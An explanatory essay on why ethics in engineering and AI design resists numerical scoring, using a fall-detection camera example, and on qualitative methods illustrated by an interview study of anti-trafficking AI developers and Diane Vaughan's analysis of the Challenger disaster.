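# Studying ethics in engineering and AI design: qualitative methods and the limits of measurement

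## Why moral questions are hard to put into numbers

Researchers who study ethics in engineering and AI design examine how the people who build technology notice moral questions in their work and what they do about them. They draw on philosophy, psychology, sociology and computer science. Some run surveys and experiments, score tests of moral reasoning, or attach metrics to products (a metric is a number used to track or compare some quality of a person, system or organisation). Others do qualitative research, which interprets words, conduct and documents. They interview engineers, spend months watching a laboratory work, or read a company's internal papers. Many studies combine the two approaches. Managers and regulators often want numbers, but moral questions can rarely be measured cleanly, as a single decision is enough to show.

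Suppose a company has built a camera system that calls for help when elderly people who live alone fall in their flats. Design A analyses the pictures inside the camera and stores nothing, but it misses some falls. Design B sends the video to a call centre, whose staff catch nearly all the falls but also see the residents undress. At the last review meeting, a manager asks whether the design is ethical enough to ship and wants the answer as a score out of ten.

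Someone would have to decide which qualities the score covers, certainly privacy and safety, and perhaps honesty towards the residents or the working conditions in the call centre. They would then need a way to measure each quality, a rule for combining the measurements into one score, and a threshold for "enough", below which the company holds the product back. Published measures help less than their number suggests. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of the computing literature, found nearly 800 measures for 11 principles of AI ethics. Most of them concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and most assess a model or its output apart from the wider system. Many offer no guidance on where to set a meaningful threshold, so the manager could measure privacy and still not know whether the result was good.

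### Constructs and the numbers that stand for them

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought terms that social scientists have long used for this problem into computer science. A construct is an abstract quality, such as fairness or moral reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. Operationalisation is the process of turning a construct into something people can record or count. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after.

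Even measuring height, which anyone can observe, requires decisions, such as whether to include shoes or hair and whether standing height is the right quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair. Given those decisions, each reading equals the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. But averaging does not remove bias, such as that on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. An ethics score has the same problem with errors, and no one can directly observe the construct it is meant to measure. Someone has to assume a link between that construct and the things people can record, and the assumption may be wrong.

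Jacobs and Wallach give examples of measures that misrepresent what they are meant to measure. Some American hospitals use software to pick out patients who would benefit from extra care, and much of that software uses the cost of a patient's past care to estimate their need for care. But cost also depends on access, and Black patients with the same needs had cost the system less. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Abigail Jacobs gives a smaller example in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021): an employer who uses past salary to measure "employee quality" builds the existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups, into the definition of quality.

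A researcher can ask whether a measure is reliable before asking whether it is valid. A reliable measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Many American school districts estimate how effective teachers are from changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on one such model one year and 96 the next, though nobody's teaching changes that much in a year.

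Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, and each raises a question about the camera's ethics score. Do the scores look plausible (face validity)? Do they cover the whole construct and nothing outside it (content validity)? Do they agree with other established measures (convergent validity)? Might they track something else, such as the size of the company's legal department (discriminant validity)? Do they predict what they should, such as complaints from residents (predictive validity)? Do they support well-founded claims about the construct (hypothesis validity)? Jacobs and Wallach concede that the line between these last two is blurry. The seventh aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens to people once an organisation starts using the scores. None of these questions has a yes-or-no answer, because validity comes in degrees and researchers establish it by argument.

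Convergence, or agreement with other measures of the same thing, is especially hard to check for an ethics score because there is no proven measure of "ethical" to compare it with. People usually have to rely on considered judgment instead. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low score from a model of teacher effectiveness, and the evidence against that score was qualitative, since her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all praised her work.

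### Ratings fix an order and no distances

The obvious way to score a design is to ask experts to rate it. Suppose two reviewers rate designs from 1 ("unacceptable") to 5 ("exemplary"). Both give design X a 3, but one gives design Y a 1 and the other gives it a 4. X averages 3 and Y averages 2.5, so X ranks higher.

But the scale is ordinal, meaning its labels rank the answers without specifying the distances between them. Any five increasing numbers would therefore record the answers equally well. If we replace 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, X still averages 3, while Y now averages (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5. The order flips even though neither reviewer has changed an opinion.

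The ranking flips because Y beats X exactly when the step from 3 to 4 is larger than the step from 1 to 3. In moral terms, the question is whether one reviewer's approval of Y makes up for the other's verdict that Y is unacceptable. Averaging the scores settles that question, without anyone having considered it, by how the labels are spaced.

Some comparisons hold for any numeric labels that increase along the scale. One reviewer still prefers X and the other still prefers Y, and the share of ratings at or above each point stays the same. All of X's ratings are 2 or higher, compared with half of Y's, but none of X's are 4 or higher, compared with half of Y's. When one design has at least as large a share at every point, its average can't be lower than the other's under any such labels, so a researcher can safely compare averages. Here X has the larger share at 2 and Y has the larger share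 at 4, so the ranking by averages depends on the labels. A useful next step would be to ask the reviewer who gave Y a 1 what was wrong with it.

### Weights come from somewhere else

Even if the reviewers' scores for the two cameras had equal steps, rather than only showing an order, the design with the higher total could still depend on how privacy and safety are weighted. Design A scores 8 on privacy and 4 on safety. Design B scores 5 on privacy and 8 on safety. With a weight of 0.7 on privacy and 0.3 on safety, A gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 and B gets 5.9. With the weights reversed, A gets 5.2 and B gets 7.1.

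A scores three points higher on privacy and four points lower on safety, so it wins only if privacy has a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57. At that weight, a point of privacy is worth one and a third points of safety. The company can't learn from the scores whether privacy is worth more than that, even if it tests the cameras for another year and gets all four scores accurate to two decimal places.

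Leaving the weights out does not help either, because the sum then depends on the scale used for each score. Adding the scores gives A 12 and B 13, which amounts to weighting the two qualities equally. If the privacy team had marked out of twenty instead of ten, A would lead 20 to 18.

Conflicts of this kind are common because measures that serve one value often weaken another. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), which sets out a training programme, gives the example of audit logs, which make it easier to hold people accountable for what a system did but create privacy risks for the people whose actions they record. Participants in the training have to say which requirement matters more in a given case and why. Outside the classroom, people often leave that decision to others. In the interviews behind *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), participants who saw trade-offs in AI consistently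 assigned responsibility for them to other people and institutions. Even a participant in a senior AI policy position described the job as giving information to the groups who would decide. When a formula assigns weights to competing values, readers may not notice that no one has taken responsibility for choosing those weights.

### Values without a common measure

Choosing weights for privacy and safety assumes that some exchange rate between them is right, or at least reasonable. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that basic values such as liberty and equality share any such measure, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this idea to AI. An AI system has to act, so it must settle on one policy, which requires a ranking that the values themselves do not provide. Writing the values down as plain-language principles, as some AI developers do, does not supply the ranking either,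 because someone or something must still decide which principle takes priority when two conflict.

Philosophers call such values, or the options that embody them, incommensurable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, revised by Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh in 2025, defines two options as incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

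The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used an example to argue that two options can be unequal even though neither is better, which sounds like a contradiction. Someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make the legal career better. Yet most people in that position would still not find it clearly better, so the careers were not equal. The same argument applies when reviewers compare the ethics of two cameras, A and B. If the cameras were equally ethical, a slightly clearer privacy notice on A ought to make it the more ethical one, but a reviewer who was torn before would probably still be torn.

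If the argument succeeds, it rules out giving each design a single score, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. Scoring designs this way therefore assumes that they are never incommensurable. *Ethics2vec* (2025), a proposal for comparing the values of automated systems with those of their users, accepts in its introduction that ethical criteria are incommensurable, but its method makes the same assumption by combining them in a weighted sum.

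Not everyone accepts the argument. One reply is that the careers do have a ranking, but the chooser does not know it. Another, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and the two careers are a borderline case. Chang (2002) argues instead, in *The possibility of parity*, that two things can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the more creative, and their gifts are too different for them to be equally creative. It still makes sense to compare them, since either is plainly more creative than a bad sculptor.

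Which of these explanations is right matters for scoring, though less than one might expect. A correct score exists only if the difficulty is ignorance. If it is vagueness, scoring one design 6.8 and the other 5.9 is more precise than the facts are. If the two designs are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal, no pair of numbers can show it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) warns against confusing this sort of difficulty with uncertainty, and uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student could know exactly what each choice would achieve and still find neither better.

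Incommensurability need not prevent a decision. On one theory of rational choice, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximisation, it is enough to choose an option that is no worse than any other, so the company could defensibly ship either camera. Andersson and Hsieh describe a problem with this theory. A person may swap a good legal career for a musical one, and then that for a slightly worse legal one. Each swap is permissible, but the person ends up clearly worse off than at the start. A product team could do the same over several releases. The usual reply is that choosing an option for a reason creates a commitment, which the chooser should stand by or openly disown. To do that, a team needs a record of its reasons, which a column of scores does not contain.

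### Words that people argue over and words that judge

We have so far used "privacy" and "safety" as if their meanings were clear. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that the proper use of some concepts involves endless dispute about what their proper use is. He imagined a bowling championship with no points system or official judges, where the title goes to whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and another for swerve or spin. Every style needs a little of each quality, but supporters rank the qualities differently, and each group believes its own team is the true champion. Gallie's real examples included art and democracy.

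For Gallie, a concept is contested in this sense when it credits somebody with an achievement, people can reasonably rank the parts of that achievement differently, and nobody can say in advance how what counts as the achievement will need to change with circumstances. The parties also know that others dispute their use of the word. Gallie argued that the teams in his example are playing the same game, rather than different games that need different names, because they all look back to one exemplar, a team or tradition that they agree played the real game, and dispute which of its qualities mattered most.

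Jacobs and Wallach classify fairness as a concept of this type. This makes content validity difficult, since no single measure is likely to cover several rival understandings. They say researchers may still measure such a concept if they state which understanding they are using, whereas some traditions in the social sciences forbid measurement until everyone agrees on a definition. They also argue that much of the debate over fairness metrics in software is a disagreement about values expressed in mathematical terms. Wallach and colleagues extended the advice to generative AI in *Position* (2025), which asks evaluators to turn a broad idea into an explicit account before building any test of it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) supplies a template for such accounts and a worksheet for checking them. An explicit account makes the choice of meaning visible,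 but it does not settle disagreement over which meaning to use.

Another difficulty is that some moral words, such as "cruel", "selfish" and "tactful", describe and evaluate at once, whereas "wrong" and "good" mainly evaluate. Bernard Williams named the first kind thick concepts in 1985, according to Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An act counts as selfish only if the person put their own interests first to some degree, and calling it selfish normally condemns it too. "Intrusive", the word a reviewer would use to describe design B, works the same way.

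Suppose the company wants to count intrusive features. It needs a rule that a clerk could apply, such as "records in a bathroom without asking". An argument by John McDowell bears on all such rules. If description and evaluation could be cleanly separated, an outsider with no feeling for the point of a word could learn from the description alone to apply it correctly to new cases. McDowell thought this was impossible. In his view, someone who could not even imagine the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" could not predict what else its users would call lewd.

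Philosophers who think the description and the judgment in a word like "selfish" can be separated have a good reply. On Stephan Burton's analysis, the word means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The description is then separate from the judgment but can't pick out the selfish acts by itself, since not every instance of putting oneself first is bad. The dispute is open, but on either view a clerk with a neutral checklist will misclassify some cases. The remedy is to use coders who understand the point of the word, which makes the result a count of their interpretations. *Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI* (Bartolo and Thomas, 2022) finds that interpretation also enters into a much plainer variable, race. Anyone who tests software for racial bias needs to know each person's race, and the answer can differ according to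 whether it came from a census form, a police officer's guess or a paid annotator.

### People respond to being scored

Scoring people can change them. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, treat commensuration, the comparison of different things by a common metric, as a form of power. They also see political stakes in any claim that something cannot be compared. Raz's work on incommensurability suggests why people make such claims. Most people are indignant if offered a large sum of money to leave a spouse for a month. On Raz's account, refusing to treat companionship and money as comparable is part of being capable of companionship, so anyone who names a price has already changed the relationship.

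Wendy Espeland later studied the rankings of American law schools with the sociologist Michael Sauder. They conducted about 170 interviews with people in legal education and found that schools were changing their services, scholarships and even their missions because of the rankings, according to the Obermann Center (2013) at the University of Iowa. Staff worked out which components of the ranking formula they could control, then set targets for the test scores and grades of the students they admitted. Interviews suit this question well because the ranking table shows only that a school rose, not how. But people who resent a ranking may blame it for changes that would have happened anyway, and 170 interviews cannot establish how much of the change the rankings caused.

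The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Jacobs and Wallach note that teachers whose jobs depend on test results teach to the test.

Teams sometimes respond to a score by improving what it is meant to measure. If the camera team's score depends on how many real falls the system misses, and the team works to miss fewer, the score has served its purpose. Problems arise when a team can raise the score without making that kind of improvement. If the company tests with staged falls by young actors, the engineers will make the system very good at detecting those falls, which may not help it detect real ones. If the privacy score gives points for a consent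 form, the team will produce a form, whether or not privacy improves. Moral constructs are especially open to this problem because the recordable signs of good conduct, such as a form, a training course or a committee, are much easier to produce than the conduct itself.

### The case for measuring anyway

Those who want numbers have good reasons, which the objections so far do not refute. Numbers let people compare cases even when no one person has seen them all, and they expose inconsistency. A reviewer who picks camera A over camera B has refused to give up three points of privacy for four of safety. Suppose the same reviewer later prefers a design that scores 6 on both qualities to one that scores 9 on privacy and 5 on safety, giving up three points of privacy for one of safety. The first choice requires a privacy weight above 4/7 and the second requires one below 1/4, so no fixed weights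 fit both. The reviewer may have a reason, perhaps that the later product is for hospitals, and now has to give it because the scores revealed an inconsistency that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

Outsiders can also check numbers. The bias in the hospital software came to light because Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues could compare predicted costs with patients' actual health. An equal bias in individual doctors' judgment would have been much harder to detect. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that this is largely why officials quantify. The US Army Corps of Engineers drew up strict rules for weighing costs and benefits when it was under attack from rivals, while French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, could rely on their own discretion. However, numbers may reduce distrust without being any more accurate than the discretion they replace.

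Waiting for a better measure can also take too long. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a workshop at which the economist Susan Athey pointed out that nobody can wait ten years for pupils' eventual earnings before judging a school programme. A short-term measure that predicts the distant outcome is extremely useful, even if imperfect, though Athey added that raising a short-term measure sometimes damages the long-term goal. The camera company will decide whether to ship even if it has no score, and unstated judgment has faults too.

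Some defenders of measurement would drop the single score but keep the separate measurements. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recommends using several conflicting metrics, on the ground that the conflicts reflect real differences among the people a system affects, and setting limits on acceptable inconsistency. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recommends that evaluators of generative AI publish profiles of a model's values instead of a scoreboard. For the cameras, this means reporting 8 and 4 beside 5 and 8 without combining them into 6.8 and 5.9. That is more honest, but the manager still has to decide, and any limit on acceptable inconsistency is itself a value judgment that someone must defend.

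In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) argue that organisations conducting impact assessments, which examine what an AI system does or may do to people, must justify their choice of metrics. Reporting every available metric does not remove this obligation, because someone must still decide which figures matter for the application. Accurate figures can also mislead, as in greenwashing, where a company reports only the environmental figures on which it does well.

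The justification they propose has two stages. Assessors first ask what a concept such as fairness is for, and use the answer to choose a conception of it, meaning a worked-out interpretation for a particular setting. Then they break the conception into measurable parts and give reasons for the weight of each. The proposal's examples include insurance, drawn from work by Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi. People may want insurance to spread costs in different ways. In health insurance, a society may decide that everyone should share all risks equally, and assessors would then measure whether premiums differ and whether everyone can afford them. In car insurance, people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, so assessors would measure whether customers who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to. Outsiders can inspect and dispute the reason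 for each choice of metric.

This approach replaces arbitrary weights with weights backed by reasons, which answers the complaint that any formula is as good as another. It helps less with contested concepts, because people may disagree about what fairness is for just as they disagree about fairness itself. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect discussion of which conception to use to remain difficult in practice, so they recommend that assessors at least state the conception they adopted and why.

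### Hard to measure and impossible to measure

People who say that ethics "cannot be measured" often mean only that it is difficult to measure, and the two claims call for different responses. Measurement is often difficult. The National Academies' *Measurement in the Social Sciences* reports the researcher George Bohrnstedt's point that even the standard measures of the physical sciences were negotiated between people. A measure does not necessarily fail because it rests on convention or took a long dispute to establish.

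A rough test is to ask whether more or better evidence would bring the two sides to agree. If two reviewers disagree about how many falls design A misses, further trials will help, provided they include frail people and dark rooms. If they disagree about whether residents feel watched, evidence exists but is harder to get, and relying on a single method can mislead. Bartolo and Thomas imagine a study of whether AI tools make doctors less attentive. Tracking eye contact across many appointments might show no difference on average, while interviews might find some patients who feel neglected and others who feel better cared for. Both results could be true. Attentiveness is hard to measure, and someone who used both methods would know more about it than someone who used only one.

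Reviewers could agree on every figure and on what the residents said, and still disagree about whether the privacy justifies the missed falls, which another trial would not settle. An assessor can adopt one conception of an acceptable trade-off, give reasons for it and soundly measure against it, but cannot measure which conception to adopt. Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni go further and hold that a benchmark of how ethical an AI system is cannot exist. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, who cite them, maintain that some choices of metric are still better than others. The two positions are compatible, since a company can have better and worse reasons for counting missed falls or recorded hours without there being any number for how ethical its camera is.

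## How a qualitative study of ethics is done: interviews on AI against human trafficking

Organisations that build AI often publish ethical principles, and researchers keep finding that their systems do not follow them. Researchers call this the gap between principle and practice, and usually attribute it to ignorance of the principles, a lack of tools for applying them, or insincerity. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, studied the use of AI against human trafficking, where insincerity is an unlikely explanation because people in the field broadly share the aim of ending exploitation. They interviewed fourteen people who design or govern these systems. Some of the systems link financial and travel records to find victims, others rate suppliers for the risk of forced labour, and one is a chatbot for possible victims. The participants nonetheless disagreed about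 what the aim of ending exploitation required of them.

### Choosing whom to ask

Do-Ngoc and Carmel wanted to know how people come to see something as a moral problem and what they then do about it, so they used purposive sampling, which means choosing participants for what they can tell. A random sample and a questionnaire would suit a different question, such as what share of developers worry about privacy. They looked for variety in organisations and systems, from criminal investigation and supply-chain checks to support for survivors. They approached six people through professional contacts, found three through desk research, and reached the other five through referrals from earlier interviewees, a method called snowball sampling.

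Referrals reach people who aren't on any list, but people tend to recommend colleagues they get on with, and eleven of the fourteen participants had some prior link to the authors or to another participant. Such a sample can show that a way of reasoning exists and how it works, but not how common it is. Because the field is so small, the authors protect participants by referring to them by letter and describing their jobs only in general terms.

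The interviews took place between October 2025 and February 2026 and lasted 30 to 90 minutes. They were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer prepared questions but could follow up freely. One exchange shows why that freedom is useful. Participant A, who has a background in law enforcement, described searching visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records for suspicious patterns. Asked whether demographic indicators could lead to profiling by nationality or race, A replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". On a questionnaire this would be a missing answer, but Do-Ngoc and Carmel treat it as a sign that A's profession had given A no way of talking about this harm. Their interpretation fits A's habit of treating biased data as "noise". However, A may also have stopped because of tiredness or wariness of the recorder, and one sentence is not enough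 to tell.

### From transcripts to findings

Researchers usually begin analyzing interviews by attaching codes, or short labels, to passages of the transcript. In thematic analysis, they then group the codes into themes. Do-Ngoc and Carmel worked in a similar way. Their early codes stayed close to what participants said, especially where someone justified a choice of category or a use of data. Later they traced how those choices connected to harm and rights, and compared the participants. They call the analysis abductive, meaning they moved back and forth between the transcripts and existing theory to find an explanation for puzzling passages.

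Two participants provide such a puzzle. N, who helps run the chatbot, pointed out that users may need to leave a conversation quickly "if you're being monitored". E, who develops tools for online investigations, said that where exploitation is going on, "they have no right to privacy". It is unclear whether "they" means the exploiters or everyone in the data. A researcher coding the interviews might label N's passage "traces endanger the user" and E's "traces lead to victims". Both participants care about victims, so why do they treat the same property of a system in opposite ways?

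Do-Ngoc and Carmel use two ideas from social science. An institutional logic is the set of practices and assumptions that makes certain goals and methods seem natural in a given kind of organisation. A moral economy is a community's shared sense of what counts as good or careless work. People who support survivors learn to fear exposing them, while investigators learn to fear failing to identify them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found four moral economies across all the interviews. N and E represent two of them. The third centres on companies' risks and legal compliance, and the fourth on who has the standing to describe trafficking and whether the data represent it properly.

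The researchers also looked for material that did not fit. K, an academic, worried about biased training data and about the "grey area" between trafficking, smuggling and illegal immigration. These concerns set K apart from E, even though K builds tools with police and border agencies. The researchers suggest that K's academic training supplied a second perspective. That may be right, but with only one or two people from each setting, the study cannot separate the influence of an institution from that of a person's character. People who already worry about exposure may also be more likely to choose to work with survivors.

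### Moral choices inside technical ones

Trafficking is hard to observe, so developers rely on proxies, which are things they can record in its place. Earlier research cited by Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that the features of escort advertisements that researchers treat as signs of trafficking also occur where people sell sex by choice. Proposed signs of labour trafficking also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. Choosing a proxy therefore also means deciding which innocent people will come under suspicion.

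Labels, the categories that a system assigns to people or cases, involve the same kind of choice. K objected to vulnerability classifications that prioritise only women and children, because under them "men can never have high vulnerability". G, a researcher at an international organisation, warned that changes in official figures for recorded cases reflect how many people received assistance, and may reveal little about how many were exploited. A model trained on those records would learn whom the agencies had helped.

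Sometimes a team recognized the ethical implications of a technical choice and acted on them. B's team was building a tool that asks workers about their conditions, and considered collecting photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the team decided that photographs carried "too much risk of harm" and left them out. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude from such cases that teams should record the options they rejected and why, because an ethics review that looks only at the finished system will overlook data that a team deliberately chose not to collect.

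### Where a concern can get lost

The study's main result is a sequence of four moments at which a moral concern can disappear. One of them is perception, which means noticing that there is a problem. A's difficulty with the question about profiling is an example of a difficulty with perception.

Judgement is deciding how much the concern matters. E and K both knew that linking personal data threatens privacy. E thought the seriousness of child trafficking justified extensive linking. K thought identifying individuals made the system much riskier, and accepted weaker investigations to protect human rights. H, who works on a commercial platform that rates supply chains, said that "we still need to drive revenue first".

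People need the means to act on their ethical concerns. D, who was developing a risk tool for forced labour at sea, wanted to spend time among the people it would affect, but D's fellowship provided neither the money nor the contacts, and D eventually lost motivation. Others assigned the responsibility to someone else. L, a software engineer, held that ethics is a matter for whoever applies a technology, since its maker cannot know how others will use it. But the maker's choice of data limits what later users can find out.

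The last moment, materialisation, is whether the concern ends up in the system and stays there. N's organisation designed its chatbot for someone with "an abuser looking over their shoulder". It has no accounts, stores no internet addresses, clears a session after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. E's concern for responsible AI led to spot checks for bias and audits of where data came from. Those checks make the output more reliable but don't address whether anyone should have collected the data. Some tools that F described stopped when staff left.

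Each kind of loss needs a different remedy. Training might have helped A recognise profiling, but D already knew what to do and needed time and money. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that speaking of a single gap hides these differences, and that institutions shape which concerns people notice and which they can act on.

The evidence for the first part of that conclusion is thinner than for the second, because participants could directly report D's lack of resources and the end of F's projects, while the researchers had to infer what somebody failed to perceive. The whole study also rests on what people said about their work, since the researchers neither watched anyone design a system nor tested what the systems do. They interviewed no survivors, so the study shows how professionals take account of survivors but cannot show what survivors want.

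### Other designs

Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend ethnography as a next step. An ethnographer spends a long time with a group, observing its members and talking with them, and can compare what they say about their work with what they do. The method is slow and usually covers only a few places.

Phenomenography maps the different ways people experience the same thing. Brightman, Fila and colleagues, in *Applying Phenomenography to Develop a Comprehensive Understanding of Ethics in Engineering Practice*, describe a plan to use it with engineers who make health products. Interviewers ask "Can you describe an experience you have had with ethics in engineering?" and then press for detail, in one pilot for two and a half hours. The result is an "outcome space", a set of categories arranged from less to more comprehensive. In an earlier study of how engineering students experienced human-centred design,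 the categories ranged from collecting "user input" to "empathic design". In a later analysis from the health-products project, Kim, Hess and Fila (2020), in *Experiencing Ethical Engineering Practice*, sorted incidents that had changed how engineers experienced ethics into seven categories, including workplace culture, mentorship and ethical failures. The method shows variety well, but the ranking depends partly on the researchers' own judgment of what a fuller understanding looks like.

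In a workshop, researchers bring several people together and give them a task, such as listing whom a planned system might harm. They study both the discussion and the list. Participants challenge one another, usually better than an interviewer could, but junior staff may keep quiet in front of their managers. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose individual interviews partly because some experiences might be difficult to discuss in a group.

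A vignette is a short invented situation that participants judge. In a vignette interview, everyone responds to the same case and explains their answer, so the researcher can compare their reasons. In *Promoting Research Quality to Study Mental Models of Ethics*, Hess, Katz and colleagues (2023) included a case about retaining underrepresented employees in a two-hour interview, in which participants also drew how ethics and diversity relate and criticised a professional code. However, participants have nothing at stake in an invented case, and they may act differently when their own job is at risk. A mixed-methods study combines interpretation with counting, for instance by giving a vignette to thousands of people and interviewing a few dozen of them.

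Document study uses records that people made for their own purposes, such as memos, minutes and technical reports. Because the writers were not answering a researcher, the records can show what an organisation took for granted at the time, if the reader understands the organisation's language.

### Reading the Challenger files

The American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, had failed. A presidential commission found that NASA managers had gone ahead with the launch although the contractor's engineers had warned about the cold. The seals had been damaged on flights for years before. The commission described schedule pressure, broken rules and withheld information, which made it look as if managers had knowingly gambled with lives. *Rational Choice, Situated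 Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) calls such reasoning amoral calculation, in which self-interest, economics or politics taints how people weigh costs and benefits and leads to intentional wrongdoing or harm.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same view, and chose the case because she needed an example of misconduct by an organisation that did not seek profit. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she explains how she changed her mind. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She calls her method historical ethnography, which uses documents from before an event to understand how people in another time and place made sense of things.

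In the thirteenth month she examined the three most controversial rule violations and found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules. She threw out her hypothesis and started again. Much of the misunderstanding came from words. Commission members were angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint, which they took to mean ignoring it. At NASA a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review. The commission reported in its main volume that a technician, Leon Ray, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in 1977. In his memo, Ray had actually called making "no change" to the design unacceptable, and he listed changes that would solve the problem. Another engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned of "catastrophe", but this was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. Engineers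 who wanted to convey real worry spoke of "a long day" or "a bad day". A researcher who counted alarming words in the memos would have reached the wrong conclusion.

Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found a repeating pattern. Engineers discovered damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When that flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage later. Managers and engineers, including some engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch, reached these conclusions together. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Budget and schedule pressures mattered because everyone had come to regard compromise as normal. Reviews further up did not catch the problem, because thick packages of engineering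 charts had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

Replacing the managers would help if they had been amoral, but on Vaughan's account their successors would probably repeat the mistake. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after foam insulation struck its wing. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that the investigation's findings were similar to those on Challenger. This supports Vaughan's account, but it is not independent evidence, because she sat on the investigating board.

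Some of the original criticism still holds under Vaughan's account. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette, because each success encouraged NASA to try again. Vaughan replies that engineers analysed the damage every time, but she agrees that earlier successes helped to persuade them, and she describes the process as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". People inside NASA took the risk because they found it normal, but that doesn't settle whether they should have taken it.

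### How readers can judge such work

Nobody can check Vaughan's book or fourteen interviews by repeating them and comparing averages. In the 1980s the education researcher Egon Guba proposed four criteria for qualitative work. Shenton (2004), in *Strategies for ensuring trustworthiness in qualitative research projects*, pairs each with its counterpart in quantitative research: credibility with internal validity, transferability with generalisability, dependability with reliability, and confirmability with objectivity.

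The Extension Foundation's *Extension Evaluation Matters* defines credibility as confidence in the truth of the findings. Researchers strengthen it by studying a case for a long time, comparing different kinds of source, or showing their interpretation to the participants. Vaughan could compare memos, testimony and interviews, whereas Do-Ngoc and Carmel had only interviews. They did, however, pursue cases such as K's that complicated their account.

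Transferability is the hope that findings will apply elsewhere. An interviewer describes the setting closely enough for readers to judge whether their own resembles it, rather than generalising from a random sample to a population as a pollster does. Someone who runs a hospital's software projects could recognise D's situation without believing that any particular percentage of developers share it.

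Dependability is whether the findings are consistent, and confirmability is whether they come from the participants rather than from the researcher's own interests. To judge either, a reader needs to see the procedure. Hess and Katz's team reported theirs in unusual detail. They tried out the interview on graduate students, revised it after advice from outside experts, and wrote notes after every conversation. They even mention that one interviewer kept leaving too little time for the last part. By comparison, Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe their analysis in one paragraph.

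Researchers should also tell readers how their own background and relationships affected what they heard and how they interpreted it, a practice called reflexivity. This matters in the trafficking study because six participants came through professional contacts. Do-Ngoc and Carmel discuss their participants' reflexivity at length but say little about their own.

### How many interviews are enough

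The most common objection to qualitative research is that the sample is too small, and the usual answer is saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new themes. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) looked for that point in sixty interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria about sexual behaviour and the accuracy of what people report about it. They coded the interviews in batches of six and counted the new codes. The thirty Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 (73%) had appeared after six interviews and 100 (92%) after twelve. The thirty Nigerian interviews added five.

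Many researchers have since cited twelve interviews as a rule, but Guest and his co-authors had good reasons for caution, because their participants were fairly similar and the interviewers asked everyone the same questions in the same order. A later study proposed doing ten interviews, then stopping once three more add nothing new. Another found that nine were enough to identify the range of topics, but understanding the more abstract ones took 16 to 24 or more.

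In *To saturate or not to saturate?* (2019), Braun and Clarke object to the idea behind such rules. The two psychologists developed reflexive thematic analysis, in which codes change throughout the work and themes are the researcher's interpretations. Saturation assumes that themes already exist in the transcripts, so that a researcher can tell when none remain to be found. If interpretation produces the themes, a new reading is always possible. They also find some of the evidence circular. When researchers base their themes on the interview questions and ask everyone the same questions, early saturation is almost inevitable. Braun and Clarke suspect that many researchers choose a sample size for practical reasons and claim saturation afterwards because journals expect it.

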